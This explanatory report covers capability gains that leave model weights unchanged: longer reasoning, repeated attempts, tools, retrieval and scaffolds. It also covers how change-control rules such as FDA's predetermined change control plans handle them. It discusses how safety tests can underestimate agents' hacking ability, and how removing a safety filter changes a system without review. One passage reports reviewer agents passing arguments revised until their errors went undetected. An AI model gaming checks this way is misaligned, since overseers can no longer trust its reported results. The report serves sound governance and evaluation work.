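# Capability gains without weight changes: how tools, scaffolds and longer reasoning upgrade a fixed AI model, and how change rules treat them

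## What is a pre-authorized change, and what can change besides the weights?

A pre-authorized change is an update to a product that a regulator, or a company's own safety process, approves before the maker carries it out. The maker describes the update and how it will check the result. After approval, it can release the update without a new full assessment. Regulators developed the idea for medical software. It is harder to apply to the AI models behind chatbots and coding assistants, because much of what these products can do depends on things outside the trained model, and a list of permitted updates that covers only the model leaves those things out.

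Suppose a developer trains a language model, tests it for safety and gets approval to release it. In the tests, the model answered questions in text, with a limited amount of computing for each answer. Two months later, the developer connects the model to a web browser, gives it a machine to run the programs it writes, and allows it ten times as much computing to reason about each request. The model file is identical to the one tested, but a product that could only describe how to look for mistakes in a piece of public software can now download the software, run it, and try again when an attempt fails. This counts as an update only if the rule applies to the product rather than the file, and in that case it matters whether the approval already covered the change.

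### The predetermined change control plan

US medical-device law lets the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approve changes to a device in advance. Normally, a maker must file a new marketing submission with the agency before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. A maker that retrains its software every few months could have to file each time. In 2019 the FDA proposed an alternative, which Congress wrote into law in December 2022. Under that law, a maker needs no new submission for a change that follows a predetermined change control plan the FDA has already authorized for that device.

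FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), a non-binding guidance document, describes what such a plan should contain for AI software. The latest version, issued under the same title in August 2025 (FDA, 2025), keeps the same three parts. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025), a law firm's note on the reissue, also says that after clearance or approval, covered updates need no new application. The 2024 text explains the parts as follows.

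- The description of modifications lists each planned change and the performance the device should have afterwards. FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test. The maker also states how often updates will come, whether software or staff will carry them out, and whether every device gets the same update or each hospital its own.
- The modification protocol sets out how the maker will develop, test and release each change, with pass marks fixed beforehand. It covers the handling of data, retraining, performance evaluation and the update procedure, including how users will hear of the change.
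- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the planned changes and explains how the tests in the protocol keep the risks under control.

One of the agency's hypothetical examples is intensive care software that monitors a patient's heart trace, blood pressure and blood oxygen and sounds an alarm when the patient starts to become unstable. The maker plans to reduce false alarms by retraining the software on more data. Under the plan, the new version must have a significantly lower false-alarm rate, and its sensitivity (the share of real episodes that set off the alarm) must stay within a fixed margin of the original device's. The maker retrains the software, meets both criteria, updates the label, informs users and releases the new version without a new submission.

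In another version of the example, the retrained software has the same false-alarm rate and sensitivity as before, but it can now also predict instability before it begins, and the maker wants to say so on the label. FDA would require a new submission because the plan contained no method for testing predictions. The new ability fell outside the approval even though the maker had retrained under the approved protocol. It comes to light in the example because the maker wants to advertise it, and a new claim is easy to notice when a medical device has a written statement of intended use.

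The plans can also cover changes other than retraining. FDA accepts changes to a device's inputs, the hardware it runs on, its operating system and its cloud infrastructure. In another of the agency's examples, a program that analyses photographs of skin lesions works with one specific camera, and the plan lets the maker add smartphones and tablets whose cameras meet a minimum specification. Two new phones pass the test in the protocol, so the maker can add them. A version for patients instead of clinicians would need a new submission, even though it would analyse the same features of the lesion, because the plan did not consider the risks of showing the output to lay people.

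A maker that departs from its plan risks having the device classed as adulterated and misbranded, which can lead to seizure or an injunction. Changing the plan generally requires a new submission too. Most manufacturers of AI-enabled devices do not use such plans, according to a research letter by Patryk Dabek and colleagues that looked at devices from 2023 to 2025 (reported in Eglovitch, 2026, *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*).

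In August 2026 the agency announced a discussion paper on devices built on generative AI, which writes open-ended text or produces images, and asked for comments (FDA, 2026). According to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency's device centre observes that these products change over time through the underlying model, the prompts, the guardrails or the user interface, and that the true bounds of their intended use can be uncertain. That uncertainty matters for applying the plan to general-purpose AI, because the intensive-care example depends on a clear statement of what the device is for. The discussion paper is neither draft guidance nor policy, according to National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), and does not commit the agency to anything.

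### The parts of an AI system

Describing which changes a plan covers requires names for the things that can change. Writers on AI use several of these terms loosely, so this report uses the definitions below throughout.

- Weights: the numbers inside a model that training sets and that stay fixed when someone merely uses the model. The developer in the opening case left every one of them alone.
- Model: the weights together with the computation that turns an input into an output. A language model on its own takes in text and returns text, and can neither open a web page nor save a file.
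- AI system: a model together with everything around it, meaning instructions, tools, scaffold, searchable documents, settings and safeguards. A coding assistant that a programmer opens on a laptop is an AI system.
- Configuration: one particular choice of all the parts of an AI system other than the weights. The same coding assistant with web access on and with web access off runs in two configurations.
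- Tool: a program or device that a model can operate by writing a request to it. A code runner takes a script that the model has written, executes it and returns the result.
- Scaffold, or harness: the software around a model that calls it repeatedly, passes it results and decides what happens next. A simple one runs the model's program, hands back the error message and asks for a corrected version until the program works.
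- Retrieval: searching a store of documents and putting what turns up in front of the model. A legal assistant might find three relevant rulings and paste them above the lawyer's question.
- Inference compute: the computing used when a model answers, as opposed to when a developer trains it. A model that writes out ten pages of working before its answer uses roughly ten times as much as one that writes a single page.
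- Elicitation: the work of getting a model to show the most it can do in a test. Testers do this when they try several prompts and scaffolds on a hacking exercise before they record a score.
- Capability threshold: a level of dangerous capability at which a rule or a company framework demands stronger safeguards. A company might set one at the point where a model gives a novice real help in making a biological weapon.

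In this vocabulary, an AI agent is a kind of AI system. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al., 2025) describes agents as systems that can act, plan and delegate towards a goal with little or no human oversight. A model needs tools and a scaffold before it can do much of that.

The distinction between model and system is easy to lose because people usually report test results under a model's name. Bengio and colleagues chart the scores of well-known models on tests of mathematics, programming and abstract reasoning from 2023 to the end of 2024, when OpenAI's o3 scored well above earlier models. They note in the caption that some of the newer models, including o3, benefited from improved scaffolding and more computation at test time. Part of the rise therefore came from the models' configurations, but the chart does not show how much.

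### Three sources of gain outside the base model

The fullest classification of such improvements comes from *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI. It calls capability gains "non-model gains" if they come neither from pre-training (the first and largest stage of training, on huge amounts of text) nor from the standard training that follows it, and it distinguishes three sources of them.

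Inference gain comes from using more compute when the model runs. A model can work longer on one line of reasoning, or make many attempts at once and combine the results. Within limits, this lets a small model do tasks that would otherwise require a larger one.

Systems gain comes from what a builder adds after standard training: tools, elaborate prompts, and scaffolds in which several copies of a model work together. Goemans and colleagues cite Big Sleep, a Google DeepMind system that connected a language model to a code browser and a debugger. It was the first agent of its kind to discover a zero-day, a flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about.

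Asset gain comes from combining a model with something its developer and testers did not have, such as classified data, specialised hardware or a government's own expertise. For example, an intelligence service would get an asset gain by connecting a model to its private list of undisclosed software flaws. Outsiders would have little chance of estimating the gain, because they could not see the list.

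The sources of capability gain can combine. In the opening case, the browser and the code runner bring systems gain, and the larger reasoning budget brings inference gain. The two reinforce each other, since a larger budget leaves room for more rounds of running and correcting code. Goemans and colleagues make the same observation about AI agents for cyber work.

This classification covers gains that change the weights as well as gains that do not. Goemans and colleagues count fine-tuning for a narrow use, a short round of further training on specialised examples, as a systems gain. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so it is included here only as a contrast to gains from a fixed model. Asset gain can happen with or without a weight change, because a builder can either train a model on secret documents or supply them through retrieval, which leaves the weights alone. Goemans and colleagues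 also discuss possible future sources of gain, including robot bodies and continual learning, in which a model goes on acquiring knowledge during use. Continual learning typically keeps changing the weights, so it is not a gain from a fixed model either.

*Position* argues that gains of this kind often do not matter for safety. It says that most systems built on leading models do not meaningfully advance what AI can do, and that standard tools and prompts are now so common that they "do not alter the safety calculus of the base model". The paper focuses on the minority of systems that exceed what the developer saw in testing, and predicts that elaborate scaffolds will yield more as the models inside them improve. One objection is that the base model still sets the limit, and the paper grants that many of the best-known demonstrations, including Big Sleep, relied on models at or near the frontier.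 It replies that more people can reach dangerous results as the generally available level of capability rises, even if the highest level stays with the best models. *Position* relies on other people's results and reports no experiments of its own, so its classification identifies where gains can come from, but their size still has to be measured.

On this view, the plain browser and code runner in the opening case are now standard equipment, so a developer that tested the model without them tested an unrealistic configuration. The tenfold reasoning budget is harder to approve without scrutiny, because its effect depends on how well the particular model uses extra computing to improve its answers.

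### Borderline cases

Changes to a system prompt, the standing instructions a developer puts before every conversation, are harder to classify than a new tool. They alter the configuration but not the weights. Many rewrites concern tone or house rules and add no capability. But Goemans and colleagues count elaborate prompting as a source of systems gain, so a prompt that leads the model step by step through a method for finding software flaws counts as a scaffold. The number of words changed doesn't reliably show whether a rewrite adds capability.

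Stored memory consists of notes that a system saves from earlier sessions and gives to the model in later ones. To the user, it resembles continual learning, but the notes are stored outside the model and the weights stay fixed, so it counts as a change of configuration. The developer releases the memory feature once, but each customer's configuration then keeps changing on its own, with no later release that could trigger a review. FDA's medical guidance covers something similar. It distinguishes updates that staff make from updates that software makes automatically, and uniform updates from local ones, and it suggests that makers limit how far automatic updates may go. By analogy, a developer could seek approval for a memory feature along with limits on what it may store and how much.

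A router is software that decides which of several models will answer a request. If a developer adjusts it to send more requests to the strongest model in the pool, and testers have already assessed that model in the same system, the adjustment is a configuration change, much like a larger reasoning budget. If the developer adds a new model to the pool, the system contains weights that nobody has tested in it. That is a change of model, even though the product keeps its name and the change involved no training. A company that builds on another firm's model can face the same change, and may learn of it late or not at all. According to National Law Review, FDA's discussion paper brings up monitoring both a device maker's own model and the foundation model (the general-purpose model on which the maker builds).

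Removing a safety filter, a program that blocks dangerous requests or answers, does not make the model more capable. A tester who had already switched the filter off would get the same score before and after its removal. But ordinary users can now reach more of the model's existing capability. Goemans and colleagues distinguish between failing to discover a dangerous capability and discovering it but failing to contain it. Removing a filter affects containment, so it is not a non-model gain. It is still a change to the AI system, because safeguards are part of the system, and a list of permitted changes based only on capability would allow it.

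## How does more computing at run time raise capability?

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. It uses the same weights and roughly the same amount of computing for each token, whether the token is part of a hard proof or a greeting. To make a fixed model use more computing on a question, a developer therefore has to let it generate more tokens. These tokens can form one long line of reasoning, which researchers call sequential scaling, or many separate attempts, which they call parallel scaling. The tenfold reasoning budget in the opening case could take either form.

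### One longer line of reasoning

Every token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next one. If a user asks for the product of two four-digit numbers and the model answers at once, it has to get the whole multiplication right with very little computation. If it first writes down the partial products, it can read them back and only has to add them. Writing a longer text also lets the model check its work. It can put its solution back into the original equation, find that the two sides differ, and return to an earlier step to try another approach.

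More steps can also spoil a correct answer. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*, tested a version of Google's PaLM 2 on 500 problems from MATH, a collection of high-school competition questions. The model wrote an answer and then revised it repeatedly, with up to four of its latest attempts in view. The share of correct answers rose gradually over chains of 64 revisions, but about 38% of the correct answers became wrong at a later revision. Because the last answer in a chain was therefore unreliable, the researchers chose among all the answers in the chain, by a vote or with a scoring model. Revising in sequence then did slightly better than making the same number of separate attempts.

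Revision alone worked best on easy problems, presumably because the first attempt was already close. A mix of revision and fresh starts worked best on harder problems, since a fresh start can take a different approach.

### Many attempts

Suppose a model solves a task with probability p each time it tries. The chance that it fails k times in a row is (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is

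1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a single attempt succeeds 2% of the time, ten attempts give an 18% chance of at least one success, and 100 attempts give about 87%. A task that looks out of reach in a test with one try can therefore be one where someone who pays for a few hundred tries is almost certain to succeed at least once.

The formula requires p for the particular task, but testers usually have only an average over many tasks. Suppose a model succeeds 4% of the time on half of the tasks and never on the other half. Its average is 2%, but 100 attempts at each task will solve only about 49% of all the tasks. Further attempts also add little when the model lacks a concept or misreads the question, because it tends to make the same mistake every time. Attempts that share an early plan or a misleading document tend to repeat errors in the same way.

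*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) drew up to 10,000 attempts per problem from small open models and measured coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt. On programming-contest problems, the coverage of Google's Gemma-2B rose from 0.02% with one attempt to 7.1% with 10,000. If each attempt had had the same 0.02% chance of success on every problem, coverage would have reached 86%. It was much lower because the successes came from a minority of problems. The eight models in another family, Pythia, solved none of these problems even with 10,000 attempts per problem, and no number of attempts helps when the chance of success is zero.

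The gains were substantial for stronger models. Brown and colleagues also used SWE-bench Lite, which tests whether a model can fix bugs from real reports. An open model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time fixed 43%.

They found that coverage often followed the curve c ≈ exp(a·k^b), where c is coverage, k is the number of attempts, and a and b are constants fitted to each model and task. Over much of its range, this curve is nearly straight when k is on a logarithmic scale, so each tenfold increase in attempts adds about the same number of percentage points. This could happen if some tasks had a one in ten chance of success per attempt, others one in a hundred and others one in a thousand, because each tenfold increase in attempts would bring the next group within reach. The fit was loose for some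 tasks, especially formal proofs.

### Finding the correct attempt

Coverage counts a problem as solved if any attempt is correct, but a user still has to find the correct one. Someone who makes 100 attempts at p = 0.02 and picks one at random has a 2% chance of being right, the same as with a single attempt. The formula therefore describes a usable ability only where there is a way to recognise a correct answer.

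Selecting a correct answer from many attempts works best with an exact check, such as running a program against tests or passing a formal proof to a proof checker. Any gain in coverage then becomes a gain in results. A majority vote takes the most common final answer, so it works when the right answer turns up more often than any single wrong one. If the right answer appears in 2% of attempts and one particular mistake in 30%, adding more attempts makes the mistake more certain to win. A scoring model, a second model that estimates whether an answer is right, can in principle pick out a rare correct attempt, but its own errors limit how reliably it does so.

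Brown and colleagues tested Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH problems, increasing the number of attempts per problem from 100 to 10,000. Coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt, rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. When voting or a scoring model had to select the final answer, the largest improvement in accuracy was from 40.50% to 41.41%, because these methods level off at around 100 attempts. The researchers also checked 105 chains of reasoning that led to correct answers on easier, grade-school problems. More than 90% were sound, so most of those answers were not lucky guesses, and a better selection method would have valid solutions to choose from.

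More searching can even lower accuracy when the method for selecting answers is weak. Snell and colleagues compared beam search with choosing among complete answers. In beam search, a scoring model rates partial solutions after each step, and the system continues only from the best ones. Beam search was more accurate than the simpler method with few attempts but often less accurate with many, and on easy questions its accuracy dropped as the number of attempts grew. It had found solutions that the scoring model overrated, such as those with only one or two steps or those padded with repetitive lines.

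Exact checks have faults too. Brown and colleagues found that the tests for 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems gave inconsistent results on the same repair. They also found that solutions listed as correct failed the tests for 35 of 122 programming-contest problems.

How much extra computing at run time helps depends largely on the task. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord (2025) expects it to help most on tasks that take people a long time and have objectively verifiable solutions. Breaking into a computer system often takes a long time, and the attacker can see whether the attempt worked. Advice on a laboratory procedure is harder to verify because somebody has to carry out the procedure.

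### Combining attempts

A selector keeps only the attempt it picks, although a failed attempt may contain a correct first half. In *Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models*, Venkatraman, Jain and colleagues (2025) tested a method that reuses such pieces and needs no outside checker. In their main experiments, the method works as follows.

1. The model writes 16 separate solutions to the question.
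2. For each of 16 new solutions, the software picks four of the existing ones at random, shows them to the model with the question, and asks for an improved solution.
3. The 16 new solutions replace the old ones, and the process repeats, for ten steps in all.
4. The software picks one of the final 16 at random as the answer.

The main test used Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small open model whose four billion weights stayed fixed. The scores below are percentages of problems solved. AIME and HMMT are mathematics competitions, LiveCodeBench tests programming, and SuperGPQA tests graduate-level knowledge.

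| Method | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | LiveCodeBench | SuperGPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 43.91 | 27.17 | 49.63 | 41.85 |
| The model judges its own attempts | 48.23 | 32.76 | 50.90 | 46.18 |
| Ten rounds of revising one answer | 53.33 | 39.17 | 51.40 | 43.5 |
| Majority vote | 68.33 | 35.00 | not applicable | 48.2 |
| Recursive self-aggregation | 73.18 | 47.55 | 56.72 | 47.39 |

Voting and self-judging had about the same budget as the new method, roughly 160 generated solutions per question. The revising method had far less, so its lower scores are weak evidence against revision. The new method beat voting by about 5 points on AIME and 12 on HMMT, though each of those sets has only 30 problems. Voting did better on SuperGPQA, a multiple-choice test on which attempts can easily agree. Even so, the small model matched much larger reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's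 o3-mini on some tests.

The same method also improved a larger model, raising the score of Google's Gemini 3 Flash from 37.78% to 59.31% on the public set of ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract visual puzzles. With the method, Flash did better than Gemini 3 Deep Think, Google's heavy-reasoning product, at about a tenth of the cost.

The method's gains are also limited, because combining pieces of solutions can only help when the model produces good pieces. Over successive steps, the score of a single solution approached the share of problems that at least one of the 16 solutions got right, but that share did not grow. On the programming test it fell by 6 to 8%, because some correct solutions were lost along the way. Showing the model two earlier solutions instead of one gave the largest improvement, and showing more than three brought diminishing returns on most tasks.

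### What training contributes

In 2024, Snell and colleagues found that telling an existing model to correct its mistakes was largely ineffective on mathematics, so they first had to fine-tune their model on sequences of wrong answers followed by a right one. They expected later models to be able to correct themselves without this fine-tuning, and models soon gained the skill through reinforcement learning.

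In this kind of training, the model writes a group of answers to a problem whose solution is known, and a program scores each one. In the version that the Chinese company DeepSeek uses, the training software subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score, then adjusts the weights so that above-average answers become more likely and below-average answers less likely. If answers that include a check or a change of approach are right more often, the model will produce more of both. Models learn this poorly from ordinary text, because authors usually publish the finished solution without the false starts. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models, describes self-verification and error correction as results of this training in DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025.

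Goemans and colleagues also say that reasoning models arrived late because earlier models gained little from longer reasoning until developers trained them with reinforcement learning. Ord reproduces two charts from OpenAI's announcement of o1, its first reasoning model. One shows accuracy on a mathematics competition rising with the computing used for reinforcement learning, and the other shows it rising with the computing used for each answer.

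The gain from a given amount of inference compute therefore depends on the model's weights, and a gain measured on one model may not carry over to its successor. Venkatraman and colleagues gave the small Qwen model 300 steps of ordinary reinforcement learning and then applied their aggregation method. With the method, the retrained model did worse than the original on four of five test sets, because ordinary training had improved a skill that the method used only in its first step. When they added training examples in which the model had to combine four earlier solutions, it beat the original on four of the five.

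Training also affects how long a model reasons, which complicates a well-known example of inference gain. Goemans and colleagues cite DeepSeek-V3.2 because it outperformed the generally superior Gemini 3 on a series of benchmarks while using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. The figures, from *DeepSeek-V3.2* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), are for a separate variant called Speciale. DeepSeek penalized long answers when training the standard model to keep costs down. For Speciale, it reduced the penalty, trained only on reasoning data and added material on mathematical proofs. Speciale therefore has different weights from the standard model, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of more tokens.

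The results were also mixed. Speciale beat Gemini 3 Pro on four mathematics benchmarks by 1.0 to 1.7 points. On AIME 2025, it scored 96.0% with an average of 23,000 tokens per answer, against Gemini's 95.0% with 15,000. On four other benchmarks, in programming, science and general knowledge, it used 2 to 3.5 times as many tokens as Gemini and still scored lower. A longer answer can't supply facts the model doesn't have, and on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, Speciale scored 30.6% with 35,000 tokens, against Gemini's 37.7% with 15,000.

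### Cyber tasks at different token budgets

Tests of one model at several computing budgets give cleaner evidence. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, runs such tests on hacking exercises, in which a model works as an agent with tools. In a typical exercise, the agent must break in to read a short hidden string of text, so success is easy to recognise. The agent reasons at length, tries an attack, reads the result and tries again, which mixes sequential and parallel scaling.

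AISI found that success rose roughly with the logarithm of the tokens per attempt, so each doubling of the tokens added about the same number of percentage points. If a doubling adds 5 points, for example, raising success from 40% to 60% takes 16 times as many tokens, and raising it from 40% to 80% takes 256 times as many.

AISI reports that agents solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget reached 10 million tokens or more, and some tasks needed up to 50 million. Ten million tokens is on the order of a hundred novels, although an agent uses many of them to reread its earlier steps. A tester who stopped below that point would have recorded those tasks as beyond the model. Outside security work, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software-engineering tasks by about 25%. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically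 underestimate what AI agents can actually do* adds that tasks that would take a human expert longer needed more tokens, and that newer models gained disproportionately from larger budgets.

*Recent Frontier Models Scale Successfully with Massive Inference Budgets*, a second-hand summary of results from AISI and the security company Irregular, reports that older models soon stopped gaining much from extra tokens because they lost track of what they had done and planned poorly. Models released after November 2025 made productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger. These results fit the account of training above, but they don't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of other improvements.

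AISI has not found a token budget at which the strongest models stop improving. In April 2026 it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on simulated company networks with a limit of 100 million tokens. Performance was still rising at the limit, and AISI expected it to rise further with a larger budget. In May 2026, AISI described another set of tests in which it deliberately capped the budget at 2.5 million tokens. Without the cap, the models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate how long a task they could handle. AISI cautions that its samples are large enough to show the effect but too small to establish the true success rates, so the curves and plateaus could shift.

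Large token budgets are still inexpensive, even though capability rises only logarithmically with the budget. Crosley's *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* quotes prices that AISI published in July 2026. A run of 100 million tokens on a simulated network cost roughly $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with the open model GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Even at the highest of these prices, a run with ten times as many tokens would cost under $1,000. These are costs per attempt, not per successful attack, since none of the priced models completed the network.

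### How far inference can replace training

If a small model with a large budget can match a bigger one, a developer can choose where to spend its computing. Snell and colleagues worked out the terms of the exchange. Training takes about 6 × N × T operations, where N is the number of weights and T the number of training tokens. Answering takes about 2 × N × A, where A is the number of tokens the model generates for users over its lifetime. A model with M times as many weights, trained on the same data, costs M times as much in both respects. For the same total, the developer can keep the small model and multiply its computing per answer by

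M + 3 × (T/A) × (M − 1).

The larger model in the comparison is about 14 times the size of the small one, so M is 14. If the developer expects users to generate only 0.16 times as many tokens as it used in training, the small model can use about 258 times as much computing on each answer. If users generate 22 times as many, the multiple falls to about 16, because the computing saved in training is spread over more answers.

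With light use, the small model did better on easy and medium questions. The larger model was usually the better choice on the hardest questions or with heavy use. No method of using more computing at run time made much progress on the hardest fifth of the problems. The larger model gave a single answer without extra computing, so the experiment does not show how far ahead it would have been had it also been given some.

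In *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025), a model with one billion weights used extra computing at run time to outscore one with 405 billion on a 500-problem set from MATH. It required a separate scoring model, whose weights are not counted in the one billion. The best strategy for using the extra computing depended heavily on the model, the scoring model and the difficulty of the problem.

Ord roughly estimates that, across tasks, a tenfold increase in inference compute is equivalent to about a 5-fold increase in pre-training compute, and a hundredfold increase to about a 25-fold one. This counts each tenfold increase in inference compute as 0.7 of a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, based on earlier studies that put the figure between 0.5 and 1. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research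 non-profit, finds nearly the same rate, estimating that a developer that uses a tenth of the training compute needs about 25 times as much inference compute. Such a rate matters for laws that use training compute to decide which models to regulate.

The rate holds only until the curve flattens. MIRI found a plateau in models from every release period it examined, and models with more training compute scored higher at any inference budget. Larger models gained more from each extra token on long, hard tasks, while smaller ones gained more on easy tasks. These results are good evidence that the base model still sets the limit. They are weaker evidence that the limit is close to what a developer measured, since a model tested on a small budget may score far below its plateau.

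Ord thinks the plateaus are moving. He points to a chart in which OpenAI's o3 used 10,000 times as much computing as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model, and scores were still climbing. But the chart combines results from different models, so it doesn't show that one fixed model could keep improving across that whole range of computing.

Inference also adds a cost to every task, whereas a developer pays for training only once. Ord calculates that if a company raises inference compute per task a hundredfold, the same chips can serve only 1% as many tasks at once. That slows the spread of a new ability across the economy, but it is little protection against someone who needs the ability for only a few tasks and can spend their whole budget on them.

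## How do tools, retrieval and scaffolds raise capability?

A model can only draw on its weights and the text in its context, however long it reasons. Tools and retrieval add information from outside, and a scaffold controls when that happens and what the model receives next. These additions usually involve more calls to the model, so systems gain tends to come with inference gain, and published scores rarely separate the two.

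### One pass through the loop

Suppose a shop manager tells a coding assistant that the monthly sales report shows the wrong total and asks it to fix the program that produces the report.

1. The scaffold assembles a text for the model. It contains the standing instructions, a description of each tool and how to request it, and the manager's message.
2. The model writes some reasoning and then a request in the agreed format, in this case to open the file that adds up the sales.
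3. The scaffold recognises the request, checks that the configuration allows it, and runs the tool.
4. The scaffold adds the contents of the file to the text and calls the model again with all of it.
5. The model's next output notes that the program ignores refunds, gives a corrected version and requests a test run. The run fails, the scaffold adds the error message to the text, and the following call produces a version that works.
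6. The loop stops when the model writes a reply with no tool request in it, or when the scaffold reaches a limit on steps, tokens or time.

Every call uses the same weights, and the model retains nothing from earlier calls except what the scaffold includes in the next prompt. Small choices in the scaffold can therefore decide whether a task succeeds. If the scaffold shortens error messages to save tokens, it may cut the line that identifies the fault. If the scaffold stops after ten steps, the model will fail every task that needs more.

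### What each addition supplies

A model that multiplies long numbers in text can get any digit wrong, but if it can use a calculator or run the multiplication as code, it gets the exact answer. In 2023, teaching a model to use such tools still took some retraining. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) describes Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion weights that was fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and two other tools. It beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, on tests of arithmetic, facts and dates. The fine-tuning took about 0.1% of the computing used for the original training. Developers now include tool use in standard training, so adding another tool usually takes only a written description of it. A rule that applies only when weights change would therefore have covered Toolformer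 but would not cover the same upgrade today.

Search and retrieval supply facts that are newer than the training data, or too obscure for the model to recall exactly. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system that gives Gemini models tools for mathematical research. On one problem, the system looked up the exact wording of theorems in the relevant papers and applied them correctly. Gemini models without access to the papers used more general theorems and could not match the theorems' conditions to the problem.

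Running code also gives the model feedback, such as an error message or a failed test, that it could not reliably have worked out by rereading its attempt. In a problem about tilings, the AI co-mathematician turned the core of the question into a long list of true-or-false conditions and used a standard program to search for a solution. The models without the system tried to solve the problem by theory alone, which was much harder. They could also run code, but they had no good way to develop and test a larger program.

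Files give a model memory beyond its context window, the most text it can take in at once. An agent that works for a day produces far more than that. The AI co-mathematician's agents save reports, code and failed approaches to shared storage, where the model can read the relevant part in a later call.

Finally, a scaffold can divide work among several model calls, each with its own instructions and context. One call can write a proof while another writes code, and neither context needs to include the other call's failed attempts. A separate call can review the result without being given the reasoning that led to any mistakes in it.

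These additions differ widely in how much computing they use. Davidson and colleagues estimate that Toolformer's tools added almost nothing to the computing per answer. Two methods that leave the weights unchanged used far more. LATS, an agent that searches through many possible solutions, used about 80 times as much computing as a plain answer on a programming test. Tree of thoughts, a scaffold that has the model propose and rate several next steps at each point, used about 100 times as much.

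### Reliability over many steps

Long tasks are difficult partly because errors accumulate. Suppose a task takes 20 steps, the model gets each step right 95% of the time, and one wrong step ruins the result. The chance that all 20 succeed is

0.95^20 ≈ 0.36.

Now suppose the scaffold checks each step, catches 80% of the failures and allows one retry. Out of 100 attempts at a step, 95 succeed the first time. The checker catches four of the five failures, and the retries fix 95% of those four, or 3.8. Each step now succeeds 98.8% of the time, and the chance of finishing the task is

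0.988^20 ≈ 0.79.

With the checker, the model finishes more than twice as many tasks, though it is no better at any single step. To do as well without the checker, it would have to cut its error rate per step by about three quarters. Each task requires 20 checks and, on average, less than one retry.

The example assumes that steps fail independently, that the checker never rejects a correct step, that a retry is as likely to succeed as a first attempt, and that the scaffold can undo a failed step. If a retry works only half the time because the model tends to repeat its mistake, the figure falls from 79% to 54%. If retries work as well as in the original example but the checker rejects one correct step in ten, it falls to 71%. The last assumption fails for actions such as sending an email, which the scaffold can't undo.

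The base model matters as well. At 80% per step, the same checker raises the chance of finishing from about 1% to only 22%.

A checker that is a language model can fail in less obvious ways. In the AI co-mathematician, reviewer agents must approve a report before the system marks it as finished. Zheng and colleagues found that when an agent could not repair a flawed argument, repeated revision in relatively rare cases produced a version that was still wrong but whose error the reviewers no longer detected. At other times the agents never agreed, and the reasoning got worse with each round. More retries can therefore make matters worse if the checker misses certain kinds of error, because an argument rewritten until it passes is likely to contain one of them.

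### Big Sleep

In June 2024, Glazunov and Brand (2024) of Google Project Zero, the company's team for finding software flaws, introduced an early system of this kind, a framework called Naptime. They wanted a language model to reproduce the systematic approach of a human security researcher. Naptime grew into Big Sleep, the agent with a code browser and a debugger that Goemans and colleagues use as their main example of systems gain. That autumn, Google Project Zero (2024) announced that Big Sleep had found a previously unknown and exploitable memory error in SQLite, a widely used database program. The team reported it in early October, and SQLite's developers fixed it the same day, before the faulty code reached an official release.

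Willison (2024) describes Big Sleep as based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a general-purpose model, which suggests but doesn't prove that the gain came from the tools and scaffold rather than special training. One discovery also doesn't show how often the system succeeds, how well the model would do on the same task without the tools and scaffold, or how much computing was used. Hasnain, in *From Naptime to Big Sleep*, quotes the team calling the results "highly experimental". The team thought that a fuzzer built for that target would probably have been at least as effective. A fuzzer is a conventional program that feeds software large numbers of odd inputs until something breaks. Big Sleep is therefore good evidence that a model with tools could do such work in 2024, but weak evidence of how much the tools added.

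### Two systems for abstract puzzles

ARC-AGI-2 gives better evidence because the organisers publish both scores and costs. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a hidden rule changes them. The solver must infer the rule and gets two guesses at applying it to a new grid.

The start-up Poetiq announced a system for solving ARC puzzles in November 2025. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) explains that the system has a model write a program to solve the puzzle, runs the program, checks the result and has the model fix any errors. It then combines several independent runs. The puzzles suit this loop because a computer can test each program on the example grids, where the right answer is known. Tom's Guide's *This tiny AI startup just crushed Google’s Gemini 3* reports that Poetiq did not fine-tune the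 models.

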